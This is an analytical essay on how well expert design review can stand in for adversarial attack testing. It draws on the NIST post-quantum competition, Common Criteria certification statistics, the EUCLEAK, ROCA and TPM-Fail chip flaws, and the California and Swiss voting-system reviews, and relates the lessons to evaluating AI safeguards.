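Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, note that people had attacked eight of the 69 designs by the end of 2017, in some cases within days. Attackers had broken 21 by the end of the first round, in January 2019, and later broke 12 more that had survived it.

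These figures include the rate at which attackers break weak systems, which Kaur found missing from AI laboratories' reports. In the first round of the competition, attackers broke 21 of the 33 designs now known to be weak, or 64 per cent. If the 36 designs still unbroken in 2023 were all sound, surviving the first round raised the odds that a design was sound from 36:33 to 36:12, a factor of 2.75. That is useful but modest for about a year of open attack by specialists. Bernstein warns that some of the 36 may also be breakable, and each further break would lower the factor.

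NIST's choice of designs for the second round was itself a form of expert review. NIST said security was its most important criterion, yet it kept 10 of the 12 designs that were later broken (83%) and only 18 of the 36 that were not (50%). Taken at face value, being chosen lowered the odds that a design was sound, multiplying them by 0.5 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.6.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. NIST chose designs for speed and variety as well as security. Its choices may also have drawn attackers to the chosen designs, so some of the rejected ones may be equally weak but less studied. The breaks were not independent. The last 12 came from about seven lines of attack, one of which defeated four closely related designs at once, all chosen by NIST. Bernstein is a public critic of how NIST ran the competition and helped to break at least four of the designs, but he published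 his rules and data so that others could check the count. He does not claim to have shown that NIST's judgement was worse than chance. Still, the figures do not support the idea that experts could pick out the safe designs among those that attackers had not yet broken.

The attackers in the competition had the full specifications and did much of their work as mathematics on paper, so the competition doesn't show that attacking a running system is better than reading about it. They differed from ordinary reviewers mainly in trying to break the designs rather than give an opinion on them, and in having no deadline. An independent reviewer with the same skill, purpose and time might have found many of the same flaws. This supports hostile review with a long deadline, but developers hoping to replace an attack with a review usually want something quicker.

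### SIKE and the quantum attacks that nobody found

SIKE is the best example of a flaw that took years to find. It was one of the original 69 designs, and NIST chose it for the second round and, in 2022, for the fourth. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke a version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently reported another fast attack. Later work broke a larger version in 11 seconds.

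The attack on SIKE took ten minutes to run but more than four years to discover. A statement that a safeguard "takes ten hours to beat" could refer to discovery time or running time. Once someone has discovered an attack like this one, or a universal jailbreak, anybody who has the method needs only the running time.

SIKE's design was open to both review and attack for all that time, which is reason to doubt that either could have given much assurance within a few weeks. For the same reason, the case doesn't support preferring review to attack. Across the competition as a whole, an evaluation that stopped at the end of the first round would have missed more than a third of the breaks now known.

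None of the 33 breaks involved a quantum attack, although the competition was meant to find methods that resist quantum computers. Bernstein suggests that quantum attacks may matter for only a few kinds of design, or may be too hard to find. NIST's rules may also have discouraged people from looking, because for almost every design an attack with ordinary computers was closer to meeting the official standard for a break. If the rules did discourage them, years of effort produced less evidence about quantum attacks than the number of people involved would suggest. Red teams rewarded for any successful jailbreak have a similar incentive to pursue the easiest one, and may leave the threat that most worries the developer largely untested.

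## Common Criteria certification and the vulnerabilities found afterwards

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) provides a much larger record of review and attack. Under this international standard, accredited laboratories evaluate the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. The laboratories read the vendor's documents and also make a limited attempt to break the product. According to NIAP (2023), which runs the American scheme, 31 countries use the standard under an agreement to recognise certificates. Patel (2026), who used to carry out such evaluations at an American laboratory, reports in *SoK* that an evaluation routinely takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

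### From security target to certificate

A company that wants a certificate for a firewall starts by writing a security target, a document that lists the security functions the company claims the firewall has, the parts of the product the laboratory will examine, and the company's assumptions about where customers will use it. For many kinds of product, a template called a protection profile sets most of the requirements.

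The laboratory checks the firewall only against the security target. Evaluators read the specification, the manuals and the records that identify the version they have received. They set up the firewall following the vendor's instructions, which Patel says sometimes leads only to a factory reset. They then test its functions. If the security target lists twelve encryption options and the firewall offers nine, the evaluators find out by trying each one. Much of this work is provoking failures, for example by presenting a faulty credential and checking that the firewall refuses it for the right reason.

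The evaluators also look for vulnerabilities, and their laboratory sends a full technical report to the scheme, the national body that issues certificates. The scheme reviews the report and publishes the security target with a summary of the results. The full report stays confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what the evaluators tried or how long they spent.

A guide by IPA, the agency that runs Japan's certification scheme, describes how evaluators look for vulnerabilities under an earlier version of the standard. They note anything that worries them while reading the design. They also search public sources and the documents for possible weaknesses, and drop any that the stated assumptions rule out. They then estimate how hard each remaining weakness would be to exploit by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment an attacker would need. Finally,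 they attack the product.

In IPA's example, an expert could exploit a weakness within two weeks by modifying a tool from the internet. This attack scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, or 12 in total. At the three lowest levels of evaluation, a product only has to withstand attacks that score up to 9, so it would pass despite this weakness. At the next level, where the limit is 13, it would fail. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, calls weaknesses beyond the limit "residual vulnerabilities" and says that evaluators are not expected to test them. A pass therefore means that the product withstood attackers of a certain strength, and someone may still know how to break it.

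### Assurance levels and attackers

The seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, are packages of separate requirements. One is for vulnerability analysis, which has its own scale from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Common Criteria (2022) combines the two scales as follows.

| Level | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker the product must withstand | What else the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Interface specification, manuals, independent tests |
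| EAL2 | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Outline of the internal design, developer's own tests |
| EAL3 | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Fuller test coverage, controls on the development site |
| EAL4 | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | Source code, more detailed design |
| EAL5 | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | Design in a partly formal notation |
| EAL6 | AVA_VAN.5 | High | Mathematical model of selected security policies |
| EAL7 | AVA_VAN.5 | High | Formal specification and high-level design, complete repeat of developer's tests |

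Moving a product from EAL2 to EAL3, or from EAL6 to EAL7, adds review and functional testing, but the evaluation still assumes an attacker of the same strength. The highest levels of vulnerability analysis have also been vaguely defined. CSEC's *Scheme Note 11* (2013) observes that the standard then described AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 identically except for the attacker's strength. The accompanying evaluation manual had no method for AVA_VAN.5, so CSEC wrote its own guidance.

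At every level, design review helps determine what the evaluators attack. IPA lets them skip an attack if analysis shows that it would obviously take more effort than the level assumes. Design review therefore replaces some testing by narrowing what is tested. When a certified product later turns out to have a serious flaw, the design reviewers may have failed to suspect it, the testers may have failed to exploit it, or the rules may not have required either group to look for it. Outsiders usually cannot tell which happened because the full reports are confidential. Failures of certified products are therefore evidence against both design review and limited attack testing, but they do not show which is better.

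### Vulnerabilities in certified products

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes software that matched Common Criteria certificates to the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws. The certified product had at least one known vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5.4 per cent) and 274 of 3,725 archived certificates (7.4 per cent).

These shares are probably too low. The software found a matching product in the database for only 684 certificates, about 13 per cent of the total. Just over half of those had a known vulnerability, but that figure is probably too high for certified products in general, because a product often enters the database when somebody reports a flaw in it. Smartcards make up about a third of all certificates but hardly appear in the database. Leaving them out would raise the overall share of certificates with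 a known vulnerability to roughly one in ten.

Other errors could make certified products look worse than they are. When the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand, 89 per cent were right. They also counted flaws in any part of a product, including parts outside the evaluation. That reasonably measures what customers experience, but it is harsh on a laboratory that never examined the faulty part.

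Forty-one per cent of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate, and the other 59 per cent became public afterwards. Nobody can calculate from these figures what share of flaws evaluators missed, because laboratories do not publish the ones that vendors fixed during evaluation. The 41 per cent may be more embarrassing for evaluators, who are supposed to search public sources. But the vendor may already have patched those flaws in the certified version, and the certification documents do not record which patches it had applied.

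The study has no matched group of uncertified products either. Its nearest comparison is with a study of the kinds of flaw found in open-source software. Memory errors and failures to check input were common in both, and the eight most common kinds of flaw in the open-source study were all among the top 15 in certified products. Evaluation does not seem to have eliminated any of these kinds of flaw, though it may have made some rarer.

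Janovsky and colleagues then examined whether products certified under stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that stricter requirements tended to accompany fewer or milder vulnerabilities.

| Requirement | Correlation with average severity | Correlation with number |
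|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Independent testing | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| Test coverage | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Overall assurance level | −0.28 | −0.02 |

The correlation between vulnerability analysis and severity is modest, though the researchers call it strong. Squaring −0.34 gives about 0.12, so vulnerability analysis would account for roughly 12 per cent of the variation in severity rankings even if the correlation were entirely causal. Its correlation with the number of vulnerabilities is close to zero.

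Vulnerability analysis scores better than functional specification, but the two rows on configuration management are a reason not to take this as evidence that attack works better than review. Configuration management means keeping track of which versions of the code and documents belong to the product. It is good practice, but it is hard to believe that it reduces the severity of flaws more than searching for vulnerabilities does. More likely, vendors who accept strict requirements are more careful in general, or sell products in which flaws tend to be less severe.

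The requirements also come in packages. A product at EAL4 must meet level 4 for functional specification, level 4 for configuration management and level 3 for vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.3), and all three levels are lower at EAL2. Products that undergo more review therefore usually face a harder attack too. Because the study cannot separate the effects of review and attack, a developer cannot use it to calculate how much adversarial testing a design review could replace.

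The correlations leave out smartcards because the smartcard industry does not report flaws mainly through the public database. Only two distinct vulnerabilities appeared for the whole category, affecting 23 certificates. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study by the same group, reports that 97 per cent of smartcards have certificates at EAL4 or above, and that smartcards account for 72 per cent of active certificates at those levels. The correlations therefore have little bearing on the products that undergo the most demanding evaluations. The low number of public reports may mean that smartcards are very secure, that few people can study them, or that their makers learn of flaws privately.

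### Where review already replaces retesting

Common Criteria lets vendors reuse earlier evaluations. Suppose a company builds a passport card on a chip that already has a certificate. The laboratory checks that the company uses the chip as its certificate requires, and spends its time on the new software instead of evaluating the chip's security again. Janovsky and colleagues found that 62 per cent of certified smartcards reuse another certified product in some way, compared with less than 3 per cent of products unrelated to smartcards.

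Building smartcards on certified chips saves money. It also helps security, because each layer gets its own evaluation and analysts can trace which cards depend on a faulty chip. But if one laboratory misses a flaw in a chip, the flaw passes into every product built on it. In November 2023, the ten most heavily reused products supported 23 per cent of all smartcards with valid certificates. Another 77 certified products depended on one Infineon chip whose software contained the ROCA flaw. The researchers also estimated that, in a group of products linked by reuse, a critical flaw in the most reused product could reach about 70 per cent of the group on average.

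Because attack methods improve after a certificate is issued, the German and Dutch schemes require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain of certificates every 18 months. Only 1 per cent of the Dutch references broke this rule, compared with 23 per cent of the German ones, though the true German figure could be lower because some reassessments may have gone unpublished. The researchers also found 14 products that relied on a component whose certificate had already been archived when the new product received its own.

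Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical AI company reuses its tests of identity checks in much the same way. The smartcard record suggests that such evidence should have an expiry date and that someone should enforce it.

Maintenance updates are a second way to avoid retesting. A vendor that makes a small change describes it in an impact analysis report, which is not public. If the scheme agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation.

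Janovsky and colleagues looked for certificates where a vulnerability had come to light after certification and before a maintenance update. They found 25 such updates and read the published documents. All of them contained some analysis of vulnerabilities, but three things troubled the researchers:

- One vendor dealt with a vulnerable feature by revising the manual, so that customers would leave the feature switched off. The feature apparently stayed in the product.
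- Another vendor used an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product received its certificate.
- Several vendors argued that a vulnerability lay outside the evaluated part of the product, and gave their reasons only in the confidential report.

The researchers do not say how many of the 25 updates had problems like these, and they chose the 25 because each involved a vulnerability, so the sample does not represent maintenance updates in general. Any of the vendors' decisions may have been sensible, since a customer who never switches on a faulty feature may be safe, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In the follow-up study, the researchers report that some vendors reacted to vulnerabilities by narrowing the scope of the certificate instead of fixing the product, which can be justified when nobody can update the faulty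 part.

### What the evaluators have to look for

Patel argues that buyers expect too much of the vulnerability analysis, imagining that skilled attackers spend weeks on a product. In American evaluations, the standard requires evaluators to search public sources and test whatever weaknesses the search suggests, assuming an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. The evaluation manual gives no method for finding unknown flaws. Patel doubts that one could be written, because discovery depends on skill, curiosity and the time remaining.

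Evaluators can miss even known flaws if the vendor does not disclose the product's components. An evaluator who does not know that a firewall contains an old encryption library cannot look up that library's vulnerabilities. CSEC tells evaluators to search for known vulnerabilities in every component they can identify and to report their search terms, which at least lets the scheme check the search. Evaluators at the higher levels must do much more than search public sources, but outsiders still found the flaws ROCA, TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK in highly certified security chips.

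Functional tests can also be less thorough than they appear. Patel explains that evaluators normally test one function at a time, so both these tests and the vulnerability analysis can miss flaws that appear only when two functions interact. Some functions are also much harder to test than others. Evaluators can easily test how a device answers a connection from their computer, but making the device start a connection under controlled conditions is often awkward. A certificate does not show which functions evaluators tested thoroughly and which they barely tested.

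After certification, the product customers use begins to differ from the one the laboratory examined, and nothing warns them when the certificate no longer applies. When the vendor issues a security patch, customers can either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Customers also change settings, perhaps to connect an old device, and forget to change them back.

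Patel lists nine kinds of failure in evaluations, from badly chosen scope to poor manuals, and thinks vendors could prevent seven of them by preparing better. The other two, shallow vulnerability analysis and drift, come from the certification model itself. Patel advises vendors who face stronger attackers to buy deeper adversarial testing separately.

Patel's analysis is qualitative and does not estimate how often any of these failures happens. Patel worked at one laboratory under the American scheme between 2019 and 2021, mainly on cryptographic functions, and says that vulnerability analysis is the topic furthest from that experience. The analysis is therefore better read as an account of how evaluations can fail than as evidence of how often they do. In the matched certificates, 40 per cent of the cases in which a vulnerability affected a product fell within the certificate's lifetime,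 which gives some support to Patel's claims about drift.

AI safeguards would drift from their certified versions faster, and their security requirements would be harder to write. Patel notes that a machine-learning component becomes a new version whenever its weights change, and that nobody has settled what a security requirement for a classifier should state. A developer that retrains its weapons classifier daily would also struggle to show in its documentation that each change was minor.

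### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

Common Criteria laboratories are independent in that vendors neither employ nor control them, but each vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson argue in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) that this encourages vendors to look for a laboratory that asks few questions and finishes quickly. Laboratories with high standards had complained of losing business.

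The scheme's review is meant to counter this pressure. A government body decides whether to issue the certificate and can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which a licence had been withdrawn. Either all the laboratories were doing acceptable work or the threat was weak, and the complaints about lost business make a weak threat more plausible.

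Their main example is a card-payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300, which its sellers advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The terminal was supposed to resist tapping, but anyone could record customers' PINs from it with cheap household tools, and criminals were already carrying out similar attacks. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated it or get a copy of the report. A licensed laboratory had in fact done the evaluation, but no government body had reviewed it or issued a certificate. The terminal was therefore never certified, although Patel says it was, and it is poor evidence about the full process. It does suggest that a laboratory's approval may be worth little when nobody checks the laboratory.

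AI evaluators such as METR and Transluce avoid part of this problem by taking no payment from developers. They still need developers' permission to do their work, and they have no equivalent of the government body that reviews a laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

### Certifying a design and certifying its use

Murdoch and colleagues trace these schemes to the 1970 Ware Report, in which a US defence task force led by Willis Ware considered how to protect classified information on shared computers. The report recommended that inspectors act for the authority responsible for running the system. The US National Security Agency followed this model when it evaluated products under an earlier standard. Vendors later began choosing commercial laboratories to evaluate their products.

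The Ware Report distinguished two kinds of certification. Design certification establishes that a system's safeguards work as intended and are acceptable in combination. Installation certification establishes that they are present and working where people use the system, and that staff procedures support them. The report called for periodic recertification as circumstances changed.

Common Criteria provides only design certification. Murdoch and colleagues illustrate this limit with the IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect encryption keys. Its hardware had the highest certificate under FIPS 140, a separate, American standard, and may have fully deserved it, but the evaluation did not cover the banking software that controlled access to the keys. In 2001, an attacker could use a flaw in that software to extract the keys after about two days of computing.

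The same gap would arise with the weapons classifier. A laboratory might test it with a refusal threshold of 0.5, while the developer runs it at 0.8 for a large business customer. Neither reviewing the design nor attacking the laboratory's copy would reveal the difference. Somebody would have to inspect the service the customer uses.

### Schemes that moved towards testing

The United States no longer uses assurance levels. Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a page from an equipment vendor, dates the change to 2013. American evaluations now follow a protection profile for each type of product. NIAP develops these profiles with vendors, laboratories and government agencies, and each one specifies the functions a product must have and the tests evaluators must run. Every firewall undergoes the same tests, so buyers can compare results more easily.

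These evaluations rely more on prescribed tests and less on reading the design, but they do not subject the product to stronger attacks. Patel describes the vulnerability analysis as basic. The rules also require exact conformance, so an evaluation may not go beyond the profile, and a vendor that wants stronger attacks tested has to arrange that separately from the certification.

A common profile makes it harder for a vendor to leave an awkward function out of the evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect to its local network, so evaluators probably never tested its network connection. Since February 2025, American policy has required a profile to cover a product's core functionality. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, by the evaluation laboratory atsec, quotes the policy's definition of core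 functionality as the main purpose for which a vendor markets the product.

France took a different approach with the CSPN, a first-level security certificate run by its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. A licensed laboratory gets a fixed and fairly short period to check a product's claims and try to defeat its protections. The vendor has to produce much less paperwork than for a typical Common Criteria evaluation, and the evaluators spend more of their time attacking the product. Because the evaluation is short, it can easily miss a flaw that takes months to discover.

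But the time limit makes the result easier to interpret, because a buyer knows roughly how much work the product withstood. With a Common Criteria certificate, the amount of effort is usually confidential. As with AI red teams, the buyer would also need to know how often the laboratories succeed against products known to be weak.

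## Certified and expert-reviewed systems that outsiders broke

Statistics on known vulnerabilities show that certified products have flaws, but they rarely show why evaluators missed a particular one. Individual cases can be more informative, because people who break a certified product usually publish what access they had and how long they took.

### EUCLEAK

A secure element is a small chip that stores secret keys and uses them to sign messages. Bank cards, passports and many computers contain one, as does the YubiKey, a token that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reported a flaw in the cryptographic library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplies with its secure elements. An attacker who opened an affected device and had access to the chip for a few minutes could obtain a signing key and use it to make a working copy of a YubiKey.

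The flaw was about 14 years old. Roche counted 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance updates for the affected chips between 2010 and 2024. The versions for computers, known as TPMs, had to withstand attackers of moderate strength, and the others had to withstand the strongest attackers that Common Criteria considers. BSI (2018), the German cybersecurity agency, certified the chip and library in the YubiKey 5 at EAL6 after the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated them.

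Evaluators at these levels read the source code and also attack the chip. In 2023, the recertification of another Infineon controller included "a variety of improved Penetration Tests", according to records collected by sec-certs. Roche, who found EUCLEAK without the source code, lists that chip's family among those with the vulnerable library. The vulnerability therefore went undetected in both review and laboratory attacks, so EUCLEAK is not evidence that testing succeeds where review fails.

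The failed assumption concerned the timing of one step in signing a message, which varied with a secret number. Infineon had disguised the number with a random mask, but the mask was too short. Roche noticed the varying time early on and was surprised to see it in such a sensitive step. Evaluators may have noticed it too and thought the mask was enough. Nobody had published an attack of this kind on the algorithm, and Roche quotes a 2020 paper that says it was therefore considered safe. If the evaluators shared that belief, adding more evaluators with the same training would probably not have helped.

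Roche's equipment cost about €10,000. He also used a €30,000 oscilloscope but thought the cheaper one would have been enough. After the few minutes with the device, the attack took about 24 hours of computing, which he expected could be cut to less than an hour with more engineering. An attacker would also need the victim's password for any account that asks for one. Finding the flaw took much longer. Roche saw the first signs of it in early 2022, developed an attack that failed in 2023, and succeeded in March 2024.

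The 77 evaluations are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they were not independent. BSI's 2018 certification reused results from 2015, and many of the certificates cover successive versions of the same few designs. If each evaluation had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 77 missing it would be only 2 per cent. Under Kaur's correction for related attempts, however, with an assumed correlation of 0.5 between evaluations, the 77 count as about two. The correlation is a guess, but a regulator who sees a long list of favourable reviews should still ask how many were done from scratch.

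The laboratories could also have followed every rule and still missed the flaw, since no evaluation gives an expert two years to pursue one suspicion. Roche's attack, like the one on SIKE, took years to discover but was quick to repeat once published. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that a team at the security consultancy NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks, using equipment made in its own laboratory. The same chip could therefore deserve a certificate one year and not the next. BSI's 2018 report allows for this by confirming the chip's resistance only on the date of certification, recommending regular reassessment when other products rely on the result, and limiting the certificate to five years.

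### The repair and the new certificates

Roche contacted Infineon on April 19, 2024, and by July 26 the company had a working patch with a longer mask. Infineon offered him a patched chip to check, but he declined because he could not verify the change without the source code. He left the job to the evaluation laboratories. The public therefore relies on the same kind of evaluation that missed the flaw to confirm the repair, although the evaluators now know where to look.

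Most chips already in use cannot receive the patch. YubiKeys cannot either, because their maker, Yubico, does not allow firmware updates. Keys it shipped from May 2024 use its own library instead of Infineon's. In *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024), Yubico rates the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10, and says it has no replacement programme. Yubico has an interest in that conclusion, but Roche also thinks people are safer with an affected key than with none. Most people are far more likely to be sent a fake login page than to have somebody borrow their key, open it and return it unnoticed.

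Yubico's list of affected products includes a series sold to customers who want France's CSPN certificate. That scheme includes a short laboratory attack, which apparently did not expose the flaw either, though the evaluators may have relied on the chip's existing certificate instead of examining the chip themselves.

Document review did help to establish who was at risk. Roche could not easily test passports and identity cards, many of which contain Infineon chips. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* quotes BSI as saying that German identity documents were safe because none combined an Infineon chip with Infineon's library. Someone with the right records can check which chip and library a document uses without attacking it.

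BSI told heise online that it had recertified three TPM products with updated software. For one of these, again evaluated by TÜV Informationstechnik, BSI (2024) describes the new software as including "optimizations and bugfixes". A customer who read only that description would not learn that the update fixed a flaw that allowed keys to be stolen.

Another product's certificate (BSI, 2024) lists two affected versions of the library next to a repaired one. In a conference talk in March 2025, Roche listed twelve new certificates and marked nine of them "Vulnerable ECC Library". He also noted that Infineon had made no public statement. The list does not prove that evaluators approved the flaw again, because a certificate may cover an old version while its instructions restrict how customers use that version. But a new certificate does not show that a chip has the repair, so customers have to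 check the version and the instructions.

### ROCA and TPM-Fail

Infineon had already had a serious failure of this kind. Its library used a shortcut to choose the large primes for RSA keys, which made them too predictable. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) called the flaw ROCA in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. An attacker needed only the public key, which owners give to everyone, and no physical access to the chip. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years of processor time, which would cost between $20,000 and $40,000 to rent, and that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost less than $100.

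Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* says that the flaw affected TPMs in millions of computers and several makers' smartcards and tokens. Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* describes shortcuts in RSA key generation as common practice, and generating keys on the card as seldom used but important. Estonia's identity cards generated keys this way, and the government suspended the certificates on about 760,000 of them because of the flaw.

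The chips affected by ROCA had passed certification, but the assumption that their shortcut for generating keys left enough randomness was wrong. A mathematician could have questioned that assumption after reading a description of the method. Infineon had not published one, so the researchers had to infer the method from the keys it produced. The evaluators presumably had access to the code, so ROCA was a failure of confidential review. Publication might have allowed other reviewers to find the problem sooner.

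TPM-Fail, published in 2019, was a side-channel attack like EUCLEAK. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues found that the time taken to sign a message could reveal secret keys in TPMs made by Intel and STMicroelectronics. The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 with additional requirements. An attacker who could already run programs on the computer could recover a key from Intel's TPM in 4 to 20 minutes. The researchers also recovered a server's key over a fast network in five hours.

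Both vendors had assumed that signing times revealed nothing useful. TPM-Fail gave evaluators good reason to re-examine timing in other signing chips. Such chips kept receiving certificates for another four years before Roche reported EUCLEAK, although his attack needed finer measurements than TPM-Fail and physical access to the chip.

### Parts that nobody had evaluated

In other cases, the evaluated part worked and the failure occurred outside it. The certified hardware of the IBM 4758, for example, was well protected. Murdoch and colleagues describe its layers of tamper-detecting mesh, resin filling, and temperature and X-ray sensors. But the banking software that ran on it, which was supposed to stop any single person from extracting an important key, had not been evaluated.

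Mike Bond, then a researcher at Cambridge, showed in 2001 that one person who could send commands to a certified device could break it without tampering with the hardware. The software had rules for each command, and its designers had assumed that commands that were safe separately would be safe in combination. A skilled reviewer could have questioned this assumption by reading the command list. The case therefore supports including the software in the evaluation, whether by review or attack. The 1970 Ware Report had already warned that tests might not be able to establish a secure boundary between certified and uncertified parts of a system.

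No government body reviewed the laboratory's work on the Ingenico i3300, a payment terminal that was easy to tap. APACS, the British banking association that ran the scheme, called such terminals "evaluated", while vendors called them "certified". Murdoch and colleagues write that the British government body responsible for Common Criteria seemed uninterested in correcting the vendors.

According to Murdoch and colleagues, banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence against customers who had lost money and disputed a payment, but often refused to disclose the certification reports. When they refused, the customer's expert could not check what the laboratory had tested. Someone harmed by an AI system would be in a similar position if the developer relied on a confidential safety review.

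### Three teams on the same voting machines

California's 2007 review of voting machines is closer to a direct comparison of methods. The Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, asked the University of California to examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Federal and state authorities had already certified all three, and laboratories that the manufacturers chose and paid had done the federal testing. David Wagner, who later compared code review with a scanner in the study of nine websites, led the work with Matt Bishop. For each system, one team read the documents, another read the source code, and a red team attacked the machines. The teams had about two months.

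| Team | Main findings | What the method left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The laboratories' reports gave little evidence of thorough security testing, and important information was missing | Whether the machines were actually weak |
| Source code review | All three systems had serious weaknesses, many of them in the basic design | Whether locks, settings and other software on the delivered machines would help or hinder an attacker |
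| Red team | Attackers could compromise all three systems, in some cases by getting past locks and seals | How many more flaws existed, and whether they had a common cause |

The source code reviewers were in the best position to judge whether the manufacturers could repair the systems. The team that examined Diebold's code found that malicious software could spread from one voting machine to others across a county. It concluded that fixing flaws one at a time would not be enough and that Diebold needed to redesign the system. A red team working from the outside can demonstrate a break-in, but it would have difficulty supporting that conclusion.

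The red teams found problems outside the manufacturers' source code. In Diebold's case, these included weaknesses in the operating system of the server that managed elections and in the physical protection of the machines. Similarly, in the websites Finifter and Wagner studied, some of the missed flaws were in code that the reviewer had not read. But the California teams could share their findings, so their reports cannot be used to calculate overlap in the same way.

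The document review revealed the most about the earlier certification, though it gave the least direct evidence about the machines. A certificate provides little assurance when the laboratory reports behind it barely mention security tests, even if the machine is secure. A regulator can check those reports cheaply before anyone examines a machine.

Manufacturers and election officials objected that the red teams had worked without the guards, seals and procedures that protect a real election. That is a fair reason not to assume that every break-in would succeed on election day. The objection is weaker against the finding about malicious software, because an attacker might need brief access to only one machine. Bishop acknowledged that the teams had not tested local procedures, but he also said that their findings were a lower bound because the teams had too little time for a thorough examination.

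In August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval of the systems, then reapproved them on conditions that included stricter security and more checking of results. A longer attack would probably have found more flaws, but after two months the combined evidence was enough for her to act.

### Flaws in Swiss Post's voting system

In 2019, people who read the published source code of a Swiss internet voting system broke it, while participants in a public intrusion test did not. Swiss Post, the national postal service, offered the system, which the Spanish company Scytl had developed. An accredited body had certified the version in use, and Swiss Post wanted approval for a newer version that whole cantons could use. Swiss rules required mathematical proofs of the newer version's security, and the authorities also required Swiss Post to publish the source code and hold the intrusion test.

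The test ran from February 25 to March 24, with prizes of up to 50,000 francs. About 3,200 people registered, and they submitted 173 reports. Swiss Post accepted 16 of these, all in its lowest severity category. Nobody broke into the electronic ballot box or changed a vote.

Swiss Post had published the code on February 7. The new system shuffled the votes to hide who had cast them, and produced a mathematical proof meant to show that nobody had altered them in the process. On March 12, while the test was still going on, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague published *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, which showed that this central guarantee did not hold. Someone who controlled a shuffling server could change votes and still produce a proof that passed the check. The security argument depended on nobody knowing a hidden relation between certain numbers, but the code gave auditors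 no way to confirm this.

Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni independently found the same flaw. The title of Haenni's report includes the name of the intrusion test, so the two efforts were not completely separate, but he too found the flaw by analysing the system's cryptography.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague described a second flaw on March 25, in *How not to prove your election outcome*. A dishonest server could turn valid votes into nonsense during decryption and again produce a proof that passed verification. They then showed that a related weakness affected the check voters use to confirm their votes. This check was also part of the older, certified version, which four cantons were using. Swiss Post acknowledged the critical errors and withdrew the system from the May vote. It later abandoned the system and developed a new one.

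The papers and Swiss Post's own results show that outsiders who read the code and proofs found critical flaws that the public test had missed. But the readers used a different threat model from the test's. Test participants attacked Swiss Post's servers from outside, and attacks on voters' own devices were out of scope. The flaws would have helped someone who already controlled a server or a voter's device. As Swiss Post pointed out, exploiting the first flaw would have required access to its infrastructure and help from several insiders, but the new system was supposed to protect the result even from dishonest insiders.

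Lewis, Pereira and Teague also succeeded where earlier expert review had failed. Swiss Post admitted that somebody had identified the first error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Finding a flaw gives no protection if nobody confirms the repair. The three researchers examined the system on their own initiative and were trying to break its guarantees, so they were more like the attackers in the NIST competition than evaluators working through a list of requirements. When Switzerland revised its rules, the federal government took over commissioning the independent examiners, and the trials resumed in 2023 with the new system.

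Among these cases, this is the best evidence that review can replace some adversarial testing, but it depended on three conditions that few reviews of AI safeguards meet: anyone could read the code, the system came with exact mathematical claims, and the reviewers were free to publish. A developer could meet all three for the code that routes messages to a weapons classifier, but not for the classifier itself, and publishing the classifier's learned weights could help attackers practise against it.

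### The successes that nobody publishes

Cases like these cannot show how often reviewed systems hold up. Suppose experts approve 1,000 systems by one method and 20 by another, and outsiders later break ten from each group. Both methods lead to ten published failures, but the failure rate is 1 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second. Researchers also rarely publish a paper when a certified chip resists their attacks.

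The published record also leaves out laboratories' successes, because flaws that vendors fix during an evaluation stay confidential. The 77 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK may have led Infineon to fix many other flaws in its chips. If so, counting only the published failures makes evaluation look worse than it is.

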